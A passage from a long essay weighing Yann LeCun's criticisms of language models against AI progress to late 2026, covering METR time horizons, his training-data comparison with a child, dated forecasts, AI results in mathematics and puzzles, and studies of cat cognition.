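The horizons are uncertain. Cotra gives a range of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, because METR had few tasks that long. METR warned that it couldn't reliably measure anything above 16 hours with its old tasks. The November update added much longer ones, but Faisal reports that most of their human completion times are estimates. METR's own account of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in the rest of its title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

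The trend is more reliable than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis while allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 12-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours.

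Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the earlier progress look less impressive than the chart suggests, but it doesn't affect the progress in the table above, which starts at 110 minutes.

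I think the kind of task matters most here. METR's original tasks have clear goals and a computer can grade them, so an agent can often detect its mistakes, for example from an error message when it runs a program, and try again. Much real work doesn't provide feedback of this kind.

METR's November update included some work of this kind. METR asked models to design new tests of AI that its own researchers could use, and the staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The best result on test design, from Claude Opus 5.5, was "borderline above the bar"; a year earlier, every model had been clearly below it. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports similar results from the research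 group Epoch AI. None of six models, including the two strongest available, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee on its real work tasks.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares estimates based on METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google published about AI use by their own staff. According to Faisal's summary of the results, models could handle real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google at an 80% success rate. The estimates based on METR's chart were about nine hours and six hours, or 33 and 41 times as long.

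I wouldn't attribute all of that enormous difference to the models. An employee's request may be vague or even impossible, and METR's human testers start a task with as little background as the AI, which makes them slower than regular staff. But agents do very well where they can find their mistakes and much less well where nobody points them out, which is what you would expect if LeCun was right that errors pile up but wrong about whether models can repair them.

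### The four-year-old's eyes

LeCun's second argument is about data. He compares the text that a language model trains on with what a four-year-old has seen, and concludes that a model can't learn enough about the world from text. He was still making this comparison in July 2026, on stage in Paris, where he also said that language models are useful but won't lead to real intelligence (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*).

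The latest figures are in IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), a Chinese news report from 30 November about a recent interview. They are quite different from the ones he gave on the Lex Fridman Podcast in March 2024:

| | March 2024 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens of training text | 10 trillion | 20 to 30 trillion |
| Bytes per token | 2 | 3 |
| Total text | 20 terabytes | 60 to 90 terabytes |
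| Child's waking hours by age four | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| Data from the eyes, per second | 20 megabytes | 2 megabytes |
| Total seen | about 1,150 terabytes | about 115 terabytes |
| Child's lead | about 58 times | 1.3 to 1.9 times |

(A terabyte is a million megabytes, and 16,000 hours is 57.6 million seconds. LeCun rounds freely, so he gives the child's lead in 2024 as about 50 and calls both totals in 2026 roughly 100 terabytes.)

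Most of the child's lead disappeared because LeCun cut his estimate of the data sent by the eyes by a factor of ten. The new figure is better. He counts about 2 million nerve fibres for both eyes together, each carrying roughly one byte per second, for a total of about 2 megabytes per second. A 2006 study led from the University of Pennsylvania estimated that a human retina sends the brain about 10 million bits per second, or 2.5 megabytes per second for two eyes.

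LeCun was right to change the number, but he didn't change the conclusion. In 2024 he argued that a child takes in vastly more data than a language model. He now says a child takes in about the same amount by the age of four, yet he still argues that this shows text alone will never be enough. Since a thirtyfold change in the evidence left his conclusion intact, the conclusion probably never depended much on that evidence.

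The calculation also fails when applied to a cat. A cat has fewer than 200,000 fibres in each optic nerve. At a byte per second for each fibre and ten waking hours a day, a one-year-old cat has taken in about 5 terabytes. That is less than a tenth of what a language model is trained on, yet LeCun ranks the cat well ahead, so the volume of data can't explain the cat's advantage.

### Why bytes are a poor measure

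A byte count measures how much storage a signal takes up, not how much you can learn from it. By LeCun's method, an hour of looking at a blank wall comes to about 7 gigabytes, as much as 12,000 novels. "Smoking causes lung cancer" takes up 26 bytes and sums up decades of research. Fridman made this objection at the time, saying that language is already very compressed and might contain enough to build a model of the physical world.

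LeCun answered that intelligence needs "some grounding in some reality", though he said a simulated one would do. He asked Fridman to imagine a water bottle turned 90 degrees, which people can do without words. He thinks most of our knowledge is like this and that language only roughly approximates it.

This point has some merit. One of the replies to vessenes gives the example of a lion's size, which you could work out from two or three pictures but would need thousands of sentences to work out from text. Repetition in visual data can be useful too, because a learner finds out that objects persist by seeing the same cup from a thousand slightly different angles. These are reasons to think that pictures teach some things more efficiently than text does, and they don't depend on LeCun's byte counts.

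People born blind are harder to reconcile with the byte count. They get none of the 115 terabytes, and the other senses carry far less data than the eyes. Yet blind children grow up to be as intelligent as anyone else, and they know that a cup pushed off a table will fall.

Blind people also learn a surprising amount about vision. In 2021 Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues asked blind and sighted adults about colour. The blind participants were less likely to say that bananas are yellow, but they reasoned about colour in much the same way as the sighted participants. Both groups, for instance, judged that two bananas are more likely to match in colour than two cars. You can't hear or touch a colour, so the blind participants can only have learned this through language.

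Blind children show that a mind can do without nearly all the data in LeCun's calculation, and that language can pass on some understanding of things a person has never sensed. They don't show that text is enough, because they can still hear, touch and move around, which gives them plenty of the grounding he asks for.

A more practical objection is that the leading language models no longer learn only from text. In another reply to vessenes, a commenter points out that the underlying network predicts sequences of any kind, including images and sound converted into tokens. LeCun told Fridman that a separate vision system turns a picture into a list of tokens, which developers feed to the language model along with the words. He called the resulting models "basically hacks", because at the time nobody had trained them on video and they didn't understand intuitive physics.

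LeCun is a little more specific in the dialogue with Manyika. He says researchers have tried cutting video into small squares, treating each square like a word and predicting the next few frames, but "frankly, it doesn't work that well". As in 2022, his explanation is that a clip can continue in too many ways. This is a proper technical objection, and his own research tries to solve the problem. But it concerns how machines should learn from video, and doesn't support a calculation about how much text there is.

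### Does a reasoning model count as a language model?

In December 2024, OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model that did far better than earlier systems on hard mathematics and on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles designed to resist memorisation. These results seemed to contradict LeCun's claim that language models can't reason.

LeCun's fullest reply is in the 2026 dialogue with Manyika, although he doesn't mention o3 or any other reasoning model by name. He says that a pure language model only produces one token after another, without searching for an answer. In systems that do reason by search, the language model writes many candidate answers, and a separate network rates them and picks the best. LeCun says such systems "are no longer pure LLMs" and that they use "a very primitive form" of search.

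This describes some systems well. For o3's highest ARC-AGI score, OpenAI had the model attempt each puzzle 1,024 times, which is a lot like generating candidates and selecting among them. But the description doesn't fit reasoning models in general. DeepSeek's R1, whose workings are public, is a single network that writes one long text, token by token, with no second network to rate its answers. When OpenAI announced o3, its researcher Nat McAleese wrote that o1, its predecessor, was "just" a language model trained with reinforcement learning, and that o3 took the same approach further.

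So a model like R1 is a pure language model by LeCun's definition, yet it tries out ideas and drops the ones that fail. You could call this a search carried out in text. LeCun might reply that it isn't real search, because he thinks search should happen in an abstract internal representation and not in words. That may turn out to be more efficient, but it wouldn't mean that a cruder search in text can't find the answer.

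Developers may also be moving a little in LeCun's direction. Latent.Space describes GPT-6 Astra as "lightly looped". A looped network passes data through some of its layers more than once before producing a token, so more of the computation happens internally. This makes his approach harder to distinguish from everyone else's, although it isn't the optimisation procedure he wants.

One of LeCun's slides from 2023 said that the error problem wasn't fixable "without a major redesign". Whether he was right depends on whether reinforcement learning and long written working, which the industry adopted within two years, count as a major redesign. I lean towards thinking they don't, and that his warning was wrong, because models that use them still produce one token at a time and feed each one back in, which is the process his formula described.

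### His forecasts, with their deadlines

LeCun has made several predictions that have, or seem to have, a date. At Davos in January 2025, he said the current approach had three to five years left, according to TechCrunch. In March, he said on the Big Technology podcast that scaling up language models would not produce human-level AI in the near term. In October, he told a symposium at MIT that world models would take over, as the Wall Street Journal reported the following month.

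| Date | Forecast | Deadline | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | Even a "GPT 5000" trained on text is "never going to learn" that an object moves with its table | None needed | Failed by 2023 |
| July 2023 | Language models "can not be fixed to become factual" (a listener's wording) | None | Too vague |
| March 2024 | Human-level AI will take "at least a decade and probably much more" | 2034 | Open |
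| January 2025 | "within five years, nobody in their right mind would use them anymore" | January 2030 | Open |
| March 2025 | Human-level AI by scaling up language models is "not going to happen within the next two years" | March 2027 | Open |
| October 2025 | World models will be the dominant design "within three to five years" | October 2028 to October 2030 | Open |
| Early 2026 | AI will be a tool for scientists "for a long time" | None | Too vague |
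| November 2026 | Training on text alone will never produce human-level AI | None | Hard to test |

The claim about facts is too vague to test because LeCun hasn't said how low the error rate would have to go. Models still make things up, so he can call the claim correct, but people make things up as well. The last forecast is unlikely to be tested because hardly any leading developer now trains on text alone.

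The March 2025 forecast has about three months left. Some people would already call it wrong. Latent.Space reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded to GPT-6 Astra by saying that AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI at human level) had arrived. The results on judgment and everyday office work make that hard to accept, and I expect LeCun's forecast to hold through March. It is also harder to prove wrong because it was about scaling up language models, and much of the progress since then has come from reinforcement learning.

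LeCun's forecast at Davos is the boldest. He limited it to the use of language models as the main component of an AI system. This fits what he said at MIT in 2023, where, according to the notes, he treated a language model as an output layer that puts another system's conclusions into words. Nearly two of the forecast's five years have gone, and the strongest AI systems still have a language model at their centre.

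That qualification could make the forecast impossible to disprove. If reasoning models are "no longer pure LLMs", then sensible people had started to abandon language models when OpenAI released its first reasoning model, four months before he made the forecast. A fairer test would be whether the main network in the leading systems of January 2030 still generates its output one token at a time and uses each token as input for the next. If it does, he was wrong, however many other parts developers have attached to it.

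## 2023 to 2026: what systems called autocomplete went on to do

Most uses of "autocomplete" are hard to check, because they don't name anything the software can't do. LeCun named a specific limit on the Big Technology Podcast in March 2025. The host, Alex Kantrowitz, relayed a question from Dwarkesh Patel, who wondered why no language model had made a connection that led to a discovery, given that they have more or less memorised everything people have written. LeCun replied that language models give answers that fit the statistics of their training text and, in their purest form, are "incapable of inventing new things".

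He said language models were "really good at retrieval", meaning they can find an answer somebody has already written down. He thought they were not good at finding new solutions to new problems, and worse still at asking the right questions. He expected retrieval to improve until using a model felt like having a PhD sitting next to you, but he didn't think these systems would invent solutions, as a real PhD can. He called the idea of a "country of geniuses" in a data centre "complete BS".

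LeCun had made a stronger claim the year before, when he told the Financial Times, in remarks that Slashdot carries, that the models can answer accurately only if they have had the right training data.

### Answers that no training text contains

Exam results are weak evidence for or against this claim. When OpenAI announced in March 2023 that GPT-4 had done very well on a simulated bar exam, a sceptic could reasonably answer that the internet is full of bar exam questions. A proper test needs problems whose answers were in no training text. These can be new problems kept secret or problems that nobody has solved. Unsolved problems are safer because they have no known answer that could leak.

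A problem can be new even when the method for solving it is known. Hardly anyone has written down the product of 48,317 and 2,906, but a pocket calculator can compute it because somebody built in the method. LeCun told Kantrowitz that the difficult thing is to solve new problems "without being trained to solve those problems", so a fair test of his claim should use new problems where the method isn't obvious.

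### Puzzles and games with hidden rules

ARC-AGI is a series of tests that the AI researcher François Chollet designed for this purpose. In ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids. Each pair shows a grid before and after a change, such as every shape with a hole in it turning blue. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In May 2025, two months after LeCun's interview, Chollet and colleagues reported in the paper *ARC-AGI-2* that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 3%, which looked like decent support for LeCun's view.

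In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on the tests run by the nonprofit ARC Prize, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Results from smaller systems suggest that it didn't look up the answers. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) covers a yearly contest whose winning programs can run without an internet connection. The best score on the contest's private puzzles rose from 24.03% to 91.25% in a year.

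One entry uses a method that LeCun had specifically dismissed. He told Kantrowitz that having a language model produce lots of answers and then picking a good one is like writing a program by generating instructions more or less at random and checking which version works. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system in which several agents write and test small programs to turn one grid into the other, and another agent revises the results. The system scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard using an openly available Chinese model and four modest chips, with a twelve-hour limit. The method would be hopeless with random programs, but the model's guesses are good enough to make it work.

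A sceptic can still object that coloured grids are now a familiar type of puzzle. Developers can train on thousands of similar ones, so a model may have become good at grid puzzles without becoming much better at new problems.

ARC-AGI-3 is harder to prepare for. It consists of small turn-based games with no instructions, so the player has to work out the controls and the aim. When it launched in March 2026, people could solve every game, but the leading models scored under 1%. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model also used fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

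One note the model made while playing reads "L8: hub q2 (8↓). Lengths: 14=1…", which records the level, which way a central piece is facing and how long some of the mechanisms are. ARC Prize found that the model turned each game into a set of logical rules, then used its own shorthand to track the position and plan moves. That is quite close to what LeCun means by a world model.

In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) found it "extraordinarily vindicating", because he had argued for nearly a decade that AI needs explicit, symbolic models of the world. He has a point, but he had also called these systems autocomplete, which might have led people to expect that something else would build the first good model of this kind. He added that nobody knows how robust the ability is.

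People have also argued about how much of the score is due to the model. In the standard setup, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. OpenAI's setup also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses it when it gets long. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with this setup, and Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, objects to treating that as the model's own achievement. The setup does matter. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model got past the first level with the standard setup, while an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed all six levels with OpenAI's.

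Neither setup gives the model any information about the game, though. A chess player who forgot all their thinking after every move, except what they had jotted down, would play worse, and getting their memory back wouldn't be cheating. The 37-point difference is good evidence for LeCun's view that memory matters, but it also shows that developers can add a useful form of memory with ordinary software.

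The standard scores are better for comparing companies. Mowshowitz gives 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 79% for Claude Fable 5.2, both from November.

### Mathematics with a known answer

FrontierMath, from the research group Epoch AI, uses unpublished mathematics problems with definite answers that a computer can check. Mathematicians wrote the hardest set, called Tier 4, to resemble research, and a specialist might need weeks for one problem. The best model scored about 5% when Epoch launched that set in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that had defeated every AI, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

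| Test | Earlier score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3% (o3, May 2025) | 95.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | under 1% (March 2026) | 79% (Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

One weakness of FrontierMath is that OpenAI commissioned much of it and has had access to many of the problems. But Epoch held some back, and a model can't reach 97.6% by doing well only on the problems its developer has seen. A bigger weakness is that a definite answer can sometimes be guessed. A mathematician who notices a pattern in small cases can often write down the right number without being able to prove it, and a model presumably can too. Proofs of open problems avoid both weaknesses.

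### A conjecture about quantum computers

In September 2025, Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, described how GPT-5 had supplied a key step in one of his proofs. Its early attempts were wrong, and he had to explain why before it found something better. He thought he and his co-author could have found the step themselves in a week or two. Willison (2025) quotes Aaronson's verdict that AI "almost certainly can't write the whole research paper" but could help an expert who was stuck.

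Fourteen months later, an AI system proved a conjecture that Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had posed in 2009 while studying when quantum computers can be exponentially faster than ordinary ones. A quantum computer can factor large numbers quickly because the problem has a hidden repeating pattern. Aaronson and Ambainis wanted to know whether it could have a similar advantage on random data, which almost never has a pattern. They represented the data as a long string of 0s and 1s and measured the work by how many times a computer looks at it.

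The quantum computer's chance of answering "yes" is always a certain type of formula in those bits, called a polynomial. An ordinary computer can imitate it by estimating the formula's value, provided it doesn't have to read too many bits to do so. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives an example with four bits:

f = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

Flipping x₄ always changes the value by 0.5. Flipping x₃ changes it by 0.1, and flipping x₁ or x₂ changes it by 0.2 half the time and not at all otherwise. A bit's influence is the average of the squared change, so x₄ has an influence of 0.25 and no other bit has more than 0.02. If you read only x₄ and find a 1, you know the value is between 0.6 and 0.9.

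The conjecture says that some bit always has a reasonable amount of influence, however long the string is, unless the formula hardly varies at all. An ordinary computer can then read an influential bit, look for another one in what remains, and stop when none of the unread bits matters much. Aaronson and Ambainis had already proved that if this is right, quantum computers have no exponential advantage on yes-or-no questions about most random inputs. (It makes no difference to factoring.)

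Physical Superintelligence (PSI), a startup, applied its research system to the problem, using a non-public model from Anthropic. The system had a complete proof on the third day. The proof shows that if the formula varies by a fixed amount, some bit has an influence of at least about 1/d⁶, where d measures the formula's complexity. Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, accepted it.

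People also contributed a lot to the result. Aaronson and Ambainis came up with the conjecture and worked out why it mattered. PSI's staff built the system and chose the target. The proof uses earlier ideas from several mathematicians. Four researchers at MIT and Stanford, who had proved a special case in August, checked the proof and wrote a version that other experts can follow. They told PSI that everything "is brought together in a rather magical way". In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) says he thinks people would very likely have found a proof given some more years.

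If this proof counts as recombining what was in the training text, most mathematics counts as recombination too. Patel had asked why no model had made a discovery by connecting things it already knew, and this proof is an example. LeCun could make the stronger objection that PSI's system was more than a language model. Aaronson says he doesn't know how much the surrounding software contributed.

### The cheapest network, and an answer experts didn't expect

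This reply applies less well to an algorithm from later that month. Suppose you want to connect three towns by cable, and the possible links cost 3, 4 and 6. The cheapest network uses the links that cost 3 and 4. For a bigger map, you can add links from cheapest to most expensive, skipping any that would close a loop. This always gives the cheapest network, known as a minimum spanning tree, but sorting the links makes the work grow slightly faster than the map.

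For decades, computer scientists had wanted to know whether a method without random choices could do this in linear time, where a map with twice as many links takes only twice as much work. The best earlier method missed linear time by a factor that grows so slowly it never gets much above 4 on any map that could exist. The new algorithm therefore probably won't lower the cost of laying cable, but many clever people had tried and failed to find it. Aaronson's wife, also a computer scientist, spent about two years on the problem.

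Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a solution on 23 November 2026. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes their statement that GPT-6.2 Astra generated the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They then verified the result, simplified it and explained it clearly. They mention the model and its effort settings, but no special research system.

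Other papers from the same month describe a different division of work between researchers and models. *Constant-Round Massively Parallel Algorithms for Approximate MSTs in Metric Spaces* (2026) credits discussions with GPT-6 Astra for the ideas behind two of its theorems. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026) cites the new algorithm and acknowledges the Astra models' help with the writing and some of the proofs.

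A third result challenges the retrieval claim in another way, by contradicting what some experts expected. Multiplying two square tables of numbers by the school method takes eight times as much work when their width doubles. Volker Strassen found a method in the late 1960s that takes seven times as much, and researchers have been reducing the figure ever since. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that it could get as close to four as you like. OpenAI's AI proved in two steps, in October and November 2026, that the true limit is about 4.76 (the work grows as the width to the power 9/4).

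A model that returned the most common view in its training text would presumably have said four. On the podcast, Kantrowitz had quoted Thomas Wolf of the AI company Hugging Face, who said that an "Einstein in a data center" would have to ask whether everyone is wrong about something. LeCun answered that language models couldn't learn to do that in their current form. The question here was more than fifty years old, so nobody needed to come up with it, but the answer contradicted many experts.

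By the end of 2026, LeCun's claim about new solutions was wrong, at least for mathematics and theoretical computer science. The models still fail more often than they succeed. OpenAI gave one of them about 4,000 problems, of which a retrieval system should have solved none. In October, OpenAI published solutions or progress on 372, roughly one in eleven, according to figures in Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026).

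### Where the models still fail

Some of the clearest failures are in retrieval, which LeCun said language models were good at. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) reports a test of seven chatbots before the US midterm elections. In October, 14% of their answers about voting logistics were wrong or out of date. The rate was one in ten for ChatGPT and one in three for Claude. Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit behind the test says it got similar results on the website.

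One company's models can settle a conjecture in quantum computing but get polling arrangements wrong a third of the time, probably because a model can check a proof as it goes along, whereas a voter deadline from two years ago looks just as plausible as the current one. In September, Marcus called GPT-6 Astra impressive but predicted that it would perform best where answers can be verified and have plenty of trouble with open-ended tasks. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports both the model's perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 and users' complaints about its failures.

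Models are also poor judges of research. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton showed models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which was better. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with newer models, and two scored near chance while GPT-6.2 Astra fell below it. Random guessing on 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%, so the newer models may not actually be worse than the old one, though none of the models looks close to a human expert.

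LeCun told Kantrowitz that asking the right question is the most difficult thing in research, and this is probably the part of his claim that has held up best. People chose the question in every case above, which was easy because mathematicians keep lists of famous open problems. A scientist starting a new project has no such list and has to decide which of many possible questions is worth a year's work. Aaronson and Ambainis did this when they noticed that a fact about polynomials would settle a question about quantum computers, and there isn't yet a comparable example from an AI.

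LeCun has become more generous about what language models can do, though his view of their limits hasn't changed. At the VivaTech conference in 2026, he called them superhuman at translation and some coding, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*.

### Nearly everyone guessed too low

LeCun was one of many people who underestimated AI progress. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts about AI, including his own. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that the general public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, had underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while the heads of AI companies were a little too optimistic.

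| Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 AI researchers (median, December 2024) | AI solves a famous open mathematics problem in about 2054 | 2026 |
| Todd | 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd | 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a hard programming test, by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Most forecasters | AI completes three-hour tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026 | April 2026 |
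| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic reach $90 billion in combined yearly revenue by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The researchers in the top row had all published at leading conferences, so they knew how language models work, and they were wrong by nearly thirty years. Todd had argued in March 2025 that human-level AI by 2030 was a serious possibility, but he put the chance of a solution to a problem like that by the end of 2027 at only 7%. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted the sort of progress in mathematics that followed, and Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy".

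The word "autocomplete" isn't to blame for all of this, since people who never used it made the same mistake. Todd explains that AI progress had sped up in 2024 and nobody could tell in early 2025 whether the faster trend would last, so Todd often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. It is easier to revise a numerical forecast when new results arrive, as Todd did by the end of 2025, than to revise a belief that a certain kind of machine can't do something at all.

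In 2022, Astral Codex Ten suggested a much cruder method: if an AI can't do something, wait a year or two. For mathematics and programming, that rule predicted progress better than most of the experts did. It can also overestimate progress. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario from April 2025 in which AI becomes vastly superhuman within about three years, predicted faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that actual progress was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted, and later raised the estimate to about 75%. Most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd judges that they were right.

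## 2022 to 2026: have machines matched a cat in the physical world?

LeCun's comparison of AI with cats was always largely about the physical world, where a cat hunts, jumps and finds its way around with hardly any teaching. No cat can do mathematics, so an AI system that proves theorems hasn't shown him to be wrong. He tends to treat the cat's abilities as obvious, but psychologists have tested some of them, and cats do worse than you might expect.

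### What cats can and can't do

Many of the experiments test object permanence, the understanding that a thing still exists when you can't see it. Babies learn to find a toy that someone hides in front of them, and later to follow it through several hiding places. By 18 to 24 months, a child can also work out where the toy went if someone moved it secretly, for example inside a closed container. *Object permanence in domestic cats (Felis catus) using violation-of-expectancy* (Forman, Rowe and Leavens, 2025) reviews the research on cats. Cats can follow a toy they see moving between hiding places, but most studies conclude that they can't work out where it went after a secret move.

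Forman and colleagues also ran an experiment on 18 cats at home, using a toy and two cardboard boxes. In 56% of the simplest trials, the cat watched the toy go into a box but didn't find it, often because it didn't try. In a harder test, a person hid the toy, held a folder in front of the boxes, and either swapped them or pretended to. The toy then came out of either the expected box or the other one. Infants and dogs usually take more interest in the unexpected outcome, but these cats were more likely to play with the toy when it came out of the expected box. In a pilot with a transparent barrier, cats walked up to the barrier and sat in front of it.

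Cats seem to draw some conclusions from sound. In *There's no ball without noise* (2016), researchers shook a container that either rattled or stayed silent, then turned it over so that a ball fell out or didn't. If cats understand that a rattle means a ball, they should be surprised when a rattling container releases no ball or a silent one does. Why Evolution Is True's *Do cats understand the laws of physics?* (2016) argues that the results only partly support this, because the cats spent as long inspecting after a normal outcome, a ball from a rattling container, as after one of these mismatches. It also suggests that cats just find a rattling container that releases a ball very interesting. The evidence is better when the sound comes from a person. *Socio-spatial cognition in cats* describes playing an owner's voice from one loudspeaker and then from another some distance away. The cats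 were surprised when their unseen owner seemed to have teleported, but they didn't react the same way to non-social sounds.

Cats did worst on a test of cause and effect. Researchers put food out of reach of 15 cats, with a string that would bring it closer. Every cat managed to pull a single string. When two strings lay parallel and only one had food on it, no cat consistently chose the right one. When the strings crossed, one cat chose the wrong string every time and the others did no better than chance. Scientific American's *What's going on in your cat's head* suggests that the cats may have done poorly because they simply love pulling string.

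This test resembles LeCun's example of the object on the table, since both require seeing that moving one thing will move another. He said that cats understand this and that no model trained on text does, but the published evidence that cats understand it is rather poor.

Cats are also hard to test. Forman and colleagues recruited 25 cats and lost seven, mostly because the cats walked off, got scared or weren't interested. A cat that ignores a box may still know where the toy is. In *Cats Did Not Change Their Problem-Solving Behaviours after Human Demonstrations*, Arahori, Kimura and colleagues (2023) found no sign that cats got at food more efficiently after watching a person do it, but they acknowledge that the cats' nature and the experimental setting may have contributed to this.

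LeCun's description holds up much better when the task involves the cat's own body. In 2006 David McVea and Keir Pearson at the University of Alberta published an experiment in which a walking cat stepped over a low obstacle with its front legs, then stopped to eat with the obstacle between its front and back legs. The researchers quietly removed the obstacle. When the cat walked on, even ten minutes later, it still lifted its back legs high enough to clear it. That takes a lasting memory of where an object is relative to parts of the body the cat can't see.

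The evidence fits LeCun's 2022 statement that a cat has an excellent intuitive grasp of physics as it applies to its own body and its prey. It fits less well with his later statement that "any house cat can plan complex actions." In the laboratory, cats fail simple problems that a two-year-old child can solve, although their hunting and jumping look like planning.

### Counting a cat's neurons

LeCun usually says a cat has 800 million neurons. Jardim-Messeder, Lambert and colleagues (2017) estimated about 50% more in *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain*. They dissolved brain tissue in detergent, stained the freed cell nuclei, and counted a sample under a microscope.

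| Animal | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cerebral cortex |
|---|---|---|
| House cat | 1.2 billion | 250 million |
| Dog | 2.3 billion | 528 million |
| Lion | 4.7 billion | 545 million |
| Brown bear | 9.6 billion | 251 million |

The cat's neuron counts come from doubling the count for half of one cat's brain, so they are not definitive. LeCun's figure of 2 billion neurons for a dog was fairly close.

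More than three-quarters of a cat's neurons are in the cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement. The cortex, which handles much of what we would call thinking, has about 250 million, compared with about 16 billion in the human cortex. A brown bear's cortex weighs nine times as much as a cat's but has practically the same number of neurons.

None of this weakens LeCun's argument that size isn't what machines lack. At his 2024 estimate of 2,000 connections per neuron, a cat has about 1.6 trillion connections, and the higher neuron count only raises that to 2.4 trillion.

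### Language models in an animal's place

A language model has no body, so researchers can't easily give it the tests they use on cats. In the Animal-AI Environment, researchers instead recreate animal psychology experiments in a virtual arena of walls, ramps and food. The player controls a simple creature and has to reach the food, for example after the food has rolled behind a wall.

In 2022 Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues compared 52 children aged 6 to 10 with 30 AI programs trained for a competition in the arena. The programs were about as good as the children at basic navigation. They did much worse when they had to take a detour or remember food that had gone out of sight. Neither group was much good at using tools.

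In October 2024, Matteo Mecattaf and colleagues put the language models Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro into the same arena. The models saw pictures from the creature's point of view and wrote commands to move or turn. They completed some of the tasks without special training, but the children did better.

No cat has been tested in the arena, so these results don't show whether any model does better or worse than a cat. The results also date from 2024. Models improved quickly at the ARC-AGI-3 games in 2026, so the older results are a poor guide to how a current model would do in the arena.

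Video tests come closer to what LeCun means by intuitive physics. IntPhys 2, which Meta published in June 2025, uses the same idea as the experiment with the cats and the swapped boxes. It shows a model pairs of nearly identical computer-generated clips, one of which includes something impossible. An object might vanish behind a screen, change shape, jump from one place to another or pass through something solid. A model that predicts video should make bigger errors on the impossible clip, and a chatbot should be able to identify it. People are right almost every time, but most of the models scored around 50%, the score expected from guessing.

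In mid-2025, models that could pass a bar exam couldn't reliably tell that an object had vanished. That was good evidence for LeCun's view, although Meta's video models, which were built on his own approach, also struggled.

### Predicting without the pixels

AMI Labs is building LeCun's alternative, world models that predict in an abstract representation instead of in pixels or words. The company has raised a reported $1 billion, according to Dina.

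He explains the idea to Manyika using the example of gas in a container. Nobody can track every molecule, but a short formula, PV = nRT, predicts the pressure from the volume, the temperature and the amount of gas. It works because it ignores nearly everything else about the gas. He thinks deciding what to ignore is fundamental to science and probably to intelligence.

His design for a machine that does this is called a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. With video, training goes roughly like this:

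1. Hide part of a clip.
2. A network called an encoder turns the visible part into a list of numbers, its representation. An encoder does the same for the hidden part.
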